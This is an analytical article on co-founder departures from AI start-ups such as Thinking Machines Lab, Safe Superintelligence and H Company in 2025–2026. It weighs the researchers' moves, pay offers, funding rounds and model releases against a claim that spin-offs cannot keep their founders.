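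When Barret Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026, he became vice president and general manager for enterprise, according to 机器之心. Shopifreaks describes the job as selling Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to businesses. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) says the role involved contracts, pricing, help installing the products, and complaints that customers had taken to senior staff.

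The simplest explanation for why Zoph reported to the head of applications is that his job was in applications. The job was important because OpenAI had said it would drop its "side quests" and concentrate on business customers and coding, where it expected to earn its revenue.

The role seems to support the idea, raised by Kahn and Goldman in January, that the three wanted to work on products. But Zoph left after five months and his next job was in research, which is evidence against the idea, at least in his case. He has given no public explanation. Perhaps he had wanted to run a business and found that he disliked it, or perhaps OpenAI had no research post of the right rank to offer. If Simo hired him mainly to disrupt Murati's fundraising, as Kahn and Goldman's source suggested, OpenAI would have cared less about whether the job suited him.

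Much less is known about the work of Metz and Schoenholz. Simo announced that they would report to Zoph, but press reports do not describe their duties. OpenAI had hired the three as a group, but Zoph left in June.

### Zoph goes to Google and Metz to Meta

According to 机器之心, The Verge reported on 19 June that OpenAI had confirmed Zoph's departure and that he had said goodbye to colleagues on Slack. Neither OpenAI nor Zoph gave a reason. WinBuzzer warns against linking the January allegations to this second exit, and there is no evidence that they are connected.

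Zoph left OpenAI for a second time in June and announced his new job in August. On 23 June, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described him as leaving OpenAI again, and WinBuzzer published its article the same day. *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, 2026) reported on 26 August that he would join Google DeepMind after a brief return to OpenAI, but gave no date for the end of that return. His last day on the payroll may have been somewhat later than 19 June.

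At Google, Zoph became a vice president of research, the title he had held during his first period at OpenAI. Google spokesman Thomas Schoenfelder said Zoph would bring his knowledge of reinforcement learning and post-training to the team behind Gemini, the company's main family of AI models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026). It was the second time in eight months that Zoph had returned to a former employer. Google had merged Google Brain into DeepMind in 2023, after he left, and was reorganizing the combined laboratory when he returned.

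Metz moved in the same week. Axios reported on Monday 24 August that he was joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main group for advanced AI. The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* names Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, as his new manager. Meta was one of the two companies the three had talked to before January, and the one they had turned down. Metz had worked at Google before but not at Meta, so this was not a boomerang hire like his return to OpenAI.

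MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reports the hire alongside Meta's plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years. The computing power this would buy could well attract a researcher, but OpenAI was also spending enormous sums on computing, and Metz's reasons are not public.

| | OpenAI announced the hire | Left OpenAI | Time at OpenAI | Next employer |
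|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barret Zoph | 14 January 2026 | About 19 June 2026 | 156 days, or just over five months | Google DeepMind |
| Luke Metz | 14 January 2026 | By about 24 August 2026 | At most about 222 days, or just over seven months | Meta |
| Sam Schoenholz | 14 January 2026 | No departure reported | Unknown | Unknown |

These figures are measured from Simo's announcement because the men's start dates are not public. Metz's figure is an upper limit, since he may have left OpenAI some time before he started at Meta.

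Both co-founders stayed longer at Thinking Machines Lab than they did at OpenAI the second time. They spent about eleven months at the start-up, counting from its launch in February 2025, and somewhat more if they began work before then. This fits poorly with Verdict's description of people leaving spin-offs for "more stable incumbents". OpenAI may well have been more stable as a business, with its products, revenue and computing power, but neither man stayed a year after returning. Zoph had spent two years there the first time and six at Google, so the short stays are recent. They may be due to the competition for researchers in 2025 and 2026, when someone of his standing could expect another offer within weeks.

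Schoenholz may still be at OpenAI. IT之家's 27 August article mentions only that he joined the company in January, and the reports on Metz's move to Meta do not say that he went too. His departure would probably have attracted some notice after Zoph's and Metz's, but he is less well known than they are, and researchers often change jobs without an announcement. Guy may also still be there, as the press has reported nothing about her since she moved to OpenAI in January. O'Connell's next employer is not publicly known.

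## Andrew Tulloch moves to Meta and leaves within a year

Andrew Tulloch returned to Meta in October 2025, three months before Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI. He stayed about eleven months, longer than either of them, and told colleagues in September 2026 that he was leaving. A few months before his return, he had refused an offer from Meta that the press valued at up to $1.5 billion. That refusal makes his case a useful check on Verdict's claim that founders leave spin-offs mainly for pay, although nobody has disclosed what Meta eventually paid him.

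### Before Thinking Machines Lab

Tulloch grew up in Perth, Australia, and studied mathematics in Sydney and Cambridge, according to Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta*. In his eleven years at Meta he worked on machine-learning systems, the engineering for training and running models on large numbers of chips. He moved to OpenAI in 2023. He helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 there, according to his personal website, which is cited in TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*.

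OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and o3 in 2025, after Tulloch had left, so when he helped found Thinking Machines Lab he knew something about models that OpenAI's competitors had not yet seen. Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and knew his work well, so it had good reason to want him back.

### Meta tries to buy the company, then to hire its staff

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered to buy Thinking Machines Lab a few months before August 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*. When Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees in what the newspaper called a "full-scale raid". Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer*, which retells a Wired report, adds that Zuckerberg and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth,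 contacted people on WhatsApp before interviewing them.

Wired reported that the offers ranged from $200 million to more than $1 billion over several years. Zuckerberg's main target was Tulloch, whose package could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years with top bonuses and "extraordinary stock performance". Tulloch turned it down, and none of his colleagues left either.

Murati used Slack to send her staff a flattering news article about the failed raid. She also told them there was no reason to gloat and that the good press was a distraction, according to Palazzolo's *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati*.

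These refusals are evidence against the claim that a neolab cannot keep its staff once an incumbent starts bidding for them. Thinking Machines Lab had not yet released a product, and Meta was offering some of the largest pay packages ever reported, yet everyone stayed. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) suggests that the researchers probably stayed for the company's mission. Outlook Business emphasizes their freedom to do research and mentions criticism that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, has little experience in the field.

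Those explanations fit Tulloch poorly, though they may hold for his colleagues. He went to work under Wang about ten weeks after the newspaper described his refusal, and Thinking Machines Lab had not announced any change of mission in that time. He may also have had a financial reason to stay that summer, since investors had just valued the company at $12 billion and he could expect his shares to rise further.

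### What Meta disputes

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the Journal's description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said the size of any package depended on the share price rising. The Journal had already said the $1.5 billion depended on exceptional stock performance, so the two accounts are closer than Stone's wording suggests. For example, shares worth $750 million when offered would be worth $1.5 billion if the price doubled. A newspaper could fairly report the higher figure as the maximum even if the company was right to object that it had never promised that much. Meta has not published a figure.

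Meta also told Wired that the magazine's reporting "isn't right in various ways" and that Meta had made offers to only a handful of people. This is compatible with the Journal's figure of more than a dozen employees, which counted the people Zuckerberg approached, some of whom may not have received offers.

It is less clear whether Meta tried to buy the company. Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* reports that Stone denied any attempt, but in the Journal's article he said only that Meta "is not interested in acquiring" Thinking Machines Lab. That could have been true in August even if Murati had rejected a bid in the spring. Gulf News was summarizing the Journal and probably overstated his denial. The account of Zoph's meeting with Murati in January 2026 also mentions that Meta had discussed a purchase. Zuckerberg probably proposed one, but it is not known how formally.

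Gulf News puts the bid at $1 billion, which is hard to believe. In July investors paid $2 billion for about a sixth of the company, and Murati would hardly have considered selling all of it for half that amount. Gulf News may have confused the bid with the billion-dollar job offer. TNW and Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* both describe the bid without giving a price.

### A hypothetical comparison of the offer with a founder's stake

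Tulloch's stake in Thinking Machines Lab and its terms are not public. The following example is hypothetical except for the size of the reported offer and the company's valuations.

Suppose a founder owns 5% of a start-up, and a competitor offers her $1.5 billion over six years. In January 2026, Kahn and Goldman still used a valuation of $12 billion for Thinking Machines Lab. At that valuation, her stake would be worth $600 million on paper. On money alone, she should take the offer, even if she is certain the start-up will keep its value. Her stake would match the offer only if the company were worth $30 billion.

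At $50 billion, roughly the valuation Murati was discussing by November 2025, the stake is worth $2.5 billion. Suppose the start-up will either reach that value or fail completely, and call the probability of success *p*. The stake is then worth *p* × $2.5 billion on average, and it matches the offer when

*p* × $2.5 billion = $1.5 billion, which gives *p* = 0.6.

So she needs to believe that the start-up has at least a 60% chance of reaching $50 billion. That is a high probability for a company with no product, and a founder who cannot spread her risk might want even better odds.

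The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one thing in the example.

| Change | Her stake if the start-up succeeds | The offer | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 60% |
| New investors take 10% of the company | $2.25 billion | $1.5 billion | 67% |
| The competitor's shares do less well | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | 40% |
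| She would leave either job after four years | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | 40% |
| She would leave either job after eight months | Nothing | $167 million | No chance is high enough |

The second row shows dilution. When a start-up issues new shares, each old share is a smaller part of the company. If it raises $5 billion and is worth $50 billion with that money included, the new investors own 10% and her 5% becomes 4.5%. Further rounds would reduce her stake again.

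A fall in the competitor's share price, by contrast, would make its offer easier for the start-up to match. The $1.5 billion in the Journal's report was the most Tulloch could have earned. If weaker stock performance or smaller bonuses reduced the total to $1 billion, the start-up would need only a 40% chance of success.

Vesting can favour the start-up or the competing offer, depending on how long a founder stays. On the usual schedule, a founder who leaves after four years keeps her whole stake, but one who leaves after eight months keeps no shares. Meta's reported offer ran for at least six years. If it was paid evenly over six, four years at Meta would earn two-thirds of the money, and eight months would earn $167 million. Tulloch left about eight months after Thinking Machines Lab launched, so he may have forfeited his entire stake, unless his own terms were better than usual.

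A larger stake would also change the result. A 12.5% stake would have been worth $1.5 billion at the July 2025 valuation, as much as Meta's whole offer. Tulloch could therefore have refused for financial reasons if he had a large stake, expected the valuation to rise quickly, or thought the offer would pay well below its maximum.

### The return to Meta in October 2025

Tulloch told his colleagues on Friday 10 October that he was going to Meta, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. Thinking Machines Lab's first product, Tinker, had opened nine days earlier. A company spokesperson said that he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons", according to Reuters, which cited the Journal's article. Companies use that phrase for many kinds of departure, so it doesn't rule out money as a reason or explain why he chose Meta.

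By then, Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers, engineers and other staff, according to the financial news service TheFly. The Journal later reported that Tulloch joined for an undisclosed sum, according to *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), an article from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

Some later coverage treated the offer Tulloch refused as his pay. Calcalist writes that Meta hired him with a package reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion, but the same article says he turned it down. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) describes him as known for being one of the highest-paid employees in the technology industry. He may well have been, but the only published figure is for the offer he refused.

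The missing figure matters to Verdict's argument. If Meta won him over by raising its offer, his move is good evidence that an incumbent can eventually outbid a neolab. If he accepted the same terms or worse, something else must have changed between August and October, in his life or in his view of Thinking Machines Lab. He might have come to doubt the company's direction, as Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz did, though no published account reports this.

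### TBD Lab and the exit in September 2026

At Meta, Tulloch joined TBD Lab, a small team under Wang that is central to Zuckerberg's AI plans. The team is part of Superintelligence Labs, which Luke Metz also joined about two weeks before Tulloch left, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can send emails, shop online and carry out other tasks with the user's permission. Tulloch told colleagues the next day that he was leaving. Albergotti, who broke the news in Semafor, had heard from one person briefed on the matter that Tulloch had delayed leaving until the launch. If that is right, he decided to leave before the launch, so the public's reaction to Muse did not influence him. Waiting also spared Meta the loss of a well-known researcher just before an important release.

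Tulloch's reasons for leaving Meta are unknown. Semafor could not reach him, according to Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* (2026), and Meta declined to comment to the Journal. The "personal reasons" cited in October 2025 were for his departure from Thinking Machines Lab, not Meta.

On Thursday the Journal reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that Tulloch was joining Anthropic. TNW noted the same day that neither company had confirmed this and that his website still listed him at Meta. Newsquawk's *Meta (META) AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving to go to Anthropic* repeats the Journal's report without adding evidence. InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian article, says he will work on making models more efficient to train and run. That would suit his experience, but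 the article gives no source for it. The move is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. He had never worked at Anthropic, so it would not be a return to a former employer.

The exit also makes it unlikely that Tulloch was motivated only by money. If he had accepted a $1.5 billion package that paid out evenly over six years, leaving after eleven months would have cost him about $1.27 billion, or 85% of the total. But his actual package may have been much smaller or paid out much sooner, and a new employer may have compensated him for what he gave up.

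All three of Tulloch's jobs since he first left Meta have been short: thirteen months at OpenAI, about eight at Thinking Machines Lab counting from its launch, and at most eleven back at Meta. He stayed at Thinking Machines Lab for only slightly less time than at OpenAI or Meta, which are much richer. He may have worked at the start-up for nearly a year, since The Decoder dates its founding to late 2024.

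## Thinking Machines Lab after losing four of its six founders

Verdict's argument about spin-offs holds only if losing founders harms them. Losing founders does not make a company fragile if it can still raise money, hire people and release products. By the end of July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had lost four of its six co-founders. In the same year, it released its first models and negotiated a funding round at more than three times its old valuation.

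### Lilian Weng returns to OpenAI

Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave, and reports differ on the dates. *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reported her farewell letter at 12:10 on 28 July in Beijing, when it was still the evening of Monday 27 July in San Francisco. Weng wrote that the next day would be her last, so she left on Tuesday 28 July. Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026) reports that she stepped down on Tuesday and that OpenAI confirmed her return on Wednesday. The article's headline gives the gap as two days, which is correct counting from the letter.

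Weng wrote that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life. The "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically". She had felt guilty about taking sick leave while her colleagues were rushing to finish Inkling, the company's first model. She had considered a smaller role with less pressure, but decided it would not suit her because she would feel she was doing the job badly if she could not give it all her energy. She wanted a more predictable pace and clearer limits to her responsibilities.

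Murati replied that founding the company together had been precious to her and that she was glad Weng was putting her health first. There was no public quarrel like the one over Zoph in January.

Poaching normally means an employee leaves because a competitor made an offer. Weng's stated reason would have applied even if nobody had offered her a job. OpenAI confirmed her return a day after she left, so she and the company had probably been talking before she posted the letter. That is no reason to doubt her account, since someone who needs a less exhausting job may well look for one before resigning. OpenAI had also employed her from 2018 to 2024, so it did not need long to decide.

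Weng's new job still sounds demanding, however. Constantin, citing The Information, writes that she will work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to help build better ones. Ramesh (2026) writes in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* that she will lead a team on the subject. If so, she has given up less responsibility than her letter suggested she wanted to, though she no longer has to worry about whether Thinking Machines can raise its next billion dollars.

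Verdict attributed founders' departures mainly to pay. A spin-off can respond by offering founders more shares, but that would not have helped Weng. She had already considered and rejected a smaller job at Thinking Machines Lab, perhaps because it is hard to become an ordinary researcher in a company one helped to found. A large incumbent can more easily offer a senior job with clear limits. Her case therefore gives some support to Verdict's view that incumbents are more stable, but for a different reason.

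The earlier departures may also have contributed to Weng's. Seven months before her letter was the end of December 2025, about two weeks before Zoph and Metz left. Tulloch had already left, so after they went, three founders remained to do the work of six. Weng did not mention the other departures in her letter, so this is only a guess.

She may have given up less than Tulloch did. 爱范儿 counts 20 months from when she and Murati started the company, so they would have begun work before the public launch. If her shares began vesting then on the usual four-year schedule, she had earned about 42% of them, while Tulloch would have earned none.

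### Who left and who stayed

All four co-founders who left went first to a former employer. Among other staff, Devendra Chaplot joined xAI and researcher Rafael Rafailov joined Google DeepMind. A third of the team had left by early November, some for Meta, according to Стаценко's Russian business-news article *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

This figure is hard to interpret without knowing which headcount it is based on. The company had about 30 employees at its launch in February 2025, roughly 50 that August and about 100 in January 2026. A third could therefore mean about ten people if measured against the launch team, or more than 30 if measured against the January staff. The company may also have grown throughout by hiring more people than it lost. Its current headcount is not public.

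Axios described how such losses can hurt a company even when it replaces everyone who left. Research depends on trust and on what a team has learned by working together, so frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. An equally accomplished replacement doesn't know which experiments the team has already tried and why they failed.

Thinking Machines Lab had a replacement for Zoph ready. Soumith Chintala had joined from Meta in November 2025, a month after Tulloch left for Meta, and became chief technology officer as soon as Murati fired Zoph. Chintala is known for PyTorch rather than post-training, Zoph's speciality, but the company still had Schulman, who had worked on post-training with Zoph at OpenAI. It might have suffered much more if Schulman had left instead.

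Murati and Schulman were probably both still at Thinking Machines in early December 2026. Ramesh named them on 30 July as the only remaining co-founders, with Schulman as chief scientist, and press reports in November still described the company as Murati's. No one has reported that Schulman has left, and his exit would almost certainly have attracted at least as much attention as Weng's, which made news in several countries within two days.

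### Nvidia's investment and the funding round

In November 2025 Murati tried to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion to $60 billion, but the talks had failed by January, according to 爱范儿. According to Heath, the company was already struggling to raise the money before Zoph and Metz left. The departures therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though they may have ended any remaining chance of a deal.

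On 10 March, eight weeks after Zoph and Metz left, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation chips, starting in early 2027. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia also made what the announcement called a "significant investment" in the company, of undisclosed size. 爱范儿 reports that the company also signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Google Cloud for computing power.

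These deals are evidence against one explanation that Kahn and Goldman gave in January, that neolabs lose researchers because they cannot get enough chips. They are weaker evidence that investors still believed in the company. Nvidia sells the chips that Thinking Machines Lab will use, so it is likely to get some of its investment back as revenue. An investor with nothing to sell the start-up would need more confidence in it to invest the same amount.

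On 3 September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* initially reported that the company was seeking $1 billion or more in its next funding round, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new investment. The Information soon revised the amount upward, but most other outlets had already repeated the first figure. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, gives the corrected amount of $5 billion to $6 billion. About half would come from Nvidia, and the venture firm Accel is in talks to lead the round.

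The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its investors. As the lead investor in the seed round, the firm benefits if people think its stake is worth more. But misleading its own investors about a large holding would be a serious legal risk, so the figures are probably close to what the parties were discussing.

By 9 November the company was close to raising $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, according to *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026), an article on the Albanian-language news site Realiteti. By early December no one had announced that the round had closed. The $40 billion valuation is therefore still under negotiation, and such negotiations can fail, as Murati's previous attempt to raise money did.

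The early investors valued the company at $12 billion, including their own money, in July 2025. If the new round closes at a valuation of $40 billion before the new investment, their stake would be worth about 3.3 times as much, or somewhat less after allowing for the shares Nvidia received in March. Zoph and Metz would have missed a large gain, at least on paper, by leaving when they did.

The price is at least a fifth lower than the $50 billion or more that Murati was seeking in November 2025, before Zoph and Metz left. OpenAI's valuation rose by about 70% over the same period, and equal growth would have taken Thinking Machines Lab from $50 billion to $85 billion. The founders' departures could explain the gap, but nobody had agreed to pay $50 billion, so the comparison may show only that Murati had asked for too much.

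The funding evidence counts against the strongest form of Verdict's claim. After the company had lost most of its founders, investors discussed a much higher valuation than the one they had invested at when it had all six. However, the two investors named in the September report, Accel and Nvidia, already owned shares, so they knew the company better than outsiders did but also had an investment to protect.

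### From interaction models to Inkling 2

In January the company's only product was Tinker, its service for fine-tuning other developers' models. On 4 June Murati showed a new system in her first major public appearance since leaving OpenAI. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) describes the system as a preview. The company calls such systems "interaction models". The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) says they process audio, text and visual material, and do not depend on the usual exchange of prompts and answers.

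The first full model, Inkling, followed on 15 July. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens (short pieces of data) from text, images, audio and video. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them at a time. The Switch Transformer, which Zoph worked on at Google, saved computing power in the same way. Three more models came out by the end of November.

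| Model | Release | Total parameters | Parameters in use at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July 2026 | 276 billion | 12 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 594 billion | 17 billion |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November 2026 | Under 100 billion | Not stated here |

The company wrote that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", but presented it as a good starting point for customers who wanted to fine-tune their own models. In one demonstration, Inkling used Tinker to retrain itself to write without the letter "e".

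Inkling also drew heavily on work by Chinese developers. Gazeta Shqip's *Mira Murati rikthehet fuqishëm, modeli i saj i parë sfidon*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company used the architecture of DeepSeek-V3 and, after the main training, improved the model with data generated by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. This is consistent with training from scratch, because an architecture is a model's design, and a company that borrows one still has to do the expensive training.

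Borrowing a proven design helps explain how Thinking Machines could lose its chief technology officer in January and release a large model in July, since much of the knowledge it needed was public. A start-up that can copy such a design depends less on its founders than one built on their unpublished ideas. The borrowing also makes Inkling poor evidence that the remaining team could do the original research investors had hoped for.

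Heath reported in January that Thinking Machines Lab had not been training its own foundation model. If he was right, the company did most of the work on Inkling after Zoph and Metz had left. The effect of Weng's departure is harder to judge. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) appeared two days after her last day, but the company had already previewed that model alongside Inkling, so the release doesn't show how the company managed without her.

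The Inkling 2 models are a somewhat better test, although work on them may also have begun while she was there. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the new model 31 points on an index that combines many tests, 18 more than Inkling-Small. Part of the gain came from more computation per answer, as Inkling 2 Small produced about 150,000 tokens per task, four times as many as its predecessor. Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once Thinking Machines released its weights. By 3 December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* named Amazon's Ergo as the best American open-weight model.

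Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) attributes the improvement partly to a large run of reinforcement learning, including hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Reinforcement learning was one of Zoph's specialities, so the company evidently retained that ability. In a test of writing faster code for AI chips, the model solved an average of 54 of 69 tasks, against 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company also held back the weights for a planned week while outside testers checked the model's safety. Weng had built OpenAI's safety team, and Thinking Machines evidently continued its safety work without her.

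Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model passes each token through its middle layers three times, which lets it do more computation without storing more parameters. The company says the model beats every other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on two benchmarks, one of them for software engineering.

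The company released all of its own models after January, but nobody can know what it would have done if the four founders had stayed. It might have finished Inkling in April or designed something more original. It might also have released nothing by July because its leaders were still arguing about a sale.

The models do not prove commercial success either. Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying Thinking Machines Lab, and the licence planned for Inkling 2 Small allows free commercial use. The company earns money when customers fine-tune or run the models through Tinker, but they can also use a cheaper host. As a private company, it does not have to publish its revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how many customers pay.

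## Safe Superintelligence and H Company, the other start-ups Verdict named

Verdict gave two more examples of spin-offs that had lost founders, Safe Superintelligence in California and H Company in Paris. Their troubles were not very alike, although Verdict called them "similar". Safe Superintelligence lost one founder to Meta, shortly after Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company. H Company lost three of its five founders at once after a disagreement about how to run it, and a fourth ten months later.

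### Daniel Gross leaves Safe Superintelligence for Meta

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, took part in the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 and left OpenAI in May 2024. On 19 June 2024 he announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, whom Fortune (2024) describes as a former AI executive at Apple. The founders wrote that building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, was their "entire product road map", so SSI did not plan to sell anything before then.

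Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). The round valued SSI at $32 billion, more than six times the earlier figure, though it still had no product. SSI's *Updates* (2025) lists NFDG, the fund Gross ran with Friedman, among the company's first investors, so Gross had an interest in SSI as an investor as well as a founder.

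In mid-June 2025 the press reported that Meta had tried to buy SSI and been refused. Meta then made Gross an offer, according to Neowin's *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition rumors*. Gross left on 29 June, and on 3 July Sutskever published a message to SSI's staff and investors. He wrote that Gross's time at the company had "been winding down" and thanked him for his early contributions. He also mentioned rumours that companies wanted to buy SSI and said he was "flattered by their attention" but meant to finish the work.

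Neowin takes this as a comment on Meta, but Sutskever did not name Meta or confirm that anyone had made a bid. His phrase about Gross is also ambiguous. If Gross had been winding down for months, he may have decided to leave before Meta approached him, and Meta hired someone who was already available. Or the phrase may have been a polite way to describe a sudden loss. The dates fit Verdict's account, in which Meta failed to get the company and then went after one of its founders, but they do not rule out that Gross had already decided to leave.

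Gross had been SSI's chief executive, but his departure probably did less damage than his title suggests. Sutskever wrote that he was "now formally CEO" and that the technical team "continues to report to me", so Gross had not been running the research, which was all SSI did. Levy became president. Thinking Machines Lab lost more of its technical leadership when Zoph left than SSI did when Gross left.

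Verdict also described a cycle in which people leave the large AI companies and later return to them. Gross does not fit this pattern because he had never worked at Meta before. Of the three founders, only Sutskever and Levy were OpenAI researchers, although SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) describes all three that way.

Nobody has published what Meta paid Gross, though Renbarger and Weber wrote of "fat paydays" there. Given what Meta reportedly offered Tulloch that summer, Gross's package was probably very large. Gross may also have given up less by leaving than Tulloch did. His last day came a year and ten days after the founders announced SSI. The terms of his shares are not public, but if they began vesting with the announcement, on the usual four-year schedule, he had just earned the first quarter of them. For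 each 1% of SSI in his original grant, he would have kept 0.25%, worth $80 million at the April valuation. Leaving would not have affected any shares his fund had bought as an investor.

It is not certain that Gross was still at Meta in December 2026. SiliconANGLE's July 2026 article mentions his move there but no later one. The press covered the exits of Metz and Tulloch within days, and Gross is about as well known, so his departure would probably have made the news too.

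### SSI with two founders

SSI still attracted investment after losing Gross. On 27 July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a "substantial investment" in the company and said that SSI would get access to its newest chips, enough to increase its computing power about tenfold. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that SSI expected to achieve this increase within 12 months. Neither company disclosed the sum, but Verdict cited a Bloomberg report that put it at $5 billion.

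SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia made the investment after getting a rare look at SSI's secret research. The investment is therefore better evidence of confidence in SSI than the earlier rounds, in which investors seem to have relied mostly on Sutskever's reputation. However, Nvidia already owned shares in SSI and, as with Thinking Machines Lab, was investing in a company that would use its chips.

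SSI had raised about $7 billion before this deal, according to PitchBook data cited in 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). The two rounds described above total only $3 billion. If PitchBook is right, SSI raised most of its money without any announcement.

The same article found 33 people on LinkedIn who listed SSI as their employer. LinkedIn is a rough guide to headcount, but $7 billion comes to about $210 million for each of them. Thinking Machines Lab had raised about $20 million for each of its roughly 100 employees by January 2026. Verdict argued that start-ups cannot match Meta's pay, but SSI is small enough to afford to match a very large offer to one or two people, even though it must spend much of its money on computing. It either chose not to do so for Gross or could not persuade him.

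A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain Gross's exit, though Kahn and Goldman suggested it as a reason researchers leave neolabs. Four days after Gross left, Sutskever told his staff, "We have the compute." SSI was then using mainly Google's chips. By July 2026 Sutskever wanted much more compute, telling Bloomberg that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up", but Gross had been gone for a year by then and had not led the research.

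SSI had still released no notable model or research paper by that July. This was partly deliberate. According to Kahn and Goldman, Sutskever had said that SSI might not release a product until it found a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable.

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, then posted that he had been given access to what would be the year's most important new model, but he did not name the developer. 机器之心 took him to mean SSI, in which his firm is an investor. He may have meant a different company, since the firm has also invested in OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also predicted a launch soon, but SSI does not seem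 to have released a model by early December.

SSI is known to have lost only one of its three founders, Gross. The other two, including the one whose name attracted the investors, were still running it more than two years after they started. Verdict was right that Meta took him from SSI, but one departure is weak evidence that SSI struggles to keep its people.

### Three founders leave H Company

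H Company, originally called Holistic, builds AI agents. In May 2024, before it had a product, it raised $220 million in seed funding from investors including the venture firm Accel, Amazon, Samsung, the French billionaire Bernard Arnault and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Four of its five founders had come from Google DeepMind, and Bloomberg's *Billionaire-Backed French AI Startup H Loses Most Co-Founders Months After Forming* (2024) says that this was a large part of its appeal to investors.

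| Co-founder | Role in 2024 | Before H | Left H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Kantor | Co-chief executive | Stanford University | June 2025 |
| Karl Tuyls | Co-chief executive | Google DeepMind | August 2024 |
| Laurent Sifre | Chief technology officer | Google DeepMind | Still there in July 2025 |
| Daan Wierstra | Chief scientist | Google DeepMind | August 2024 |
| Julien Perolat | Head of multi-agent work | Google DeepMind | August 2024 |

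Verdict says that H was established in 2023, but Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that it formed "earlier this year". Bloomberg is more likely to be right because it was reporting that same year. The founders may have started planning the company in 2023, which would explain the difference. If Bloomberg is right, the three who left had stayed for less than eight months.

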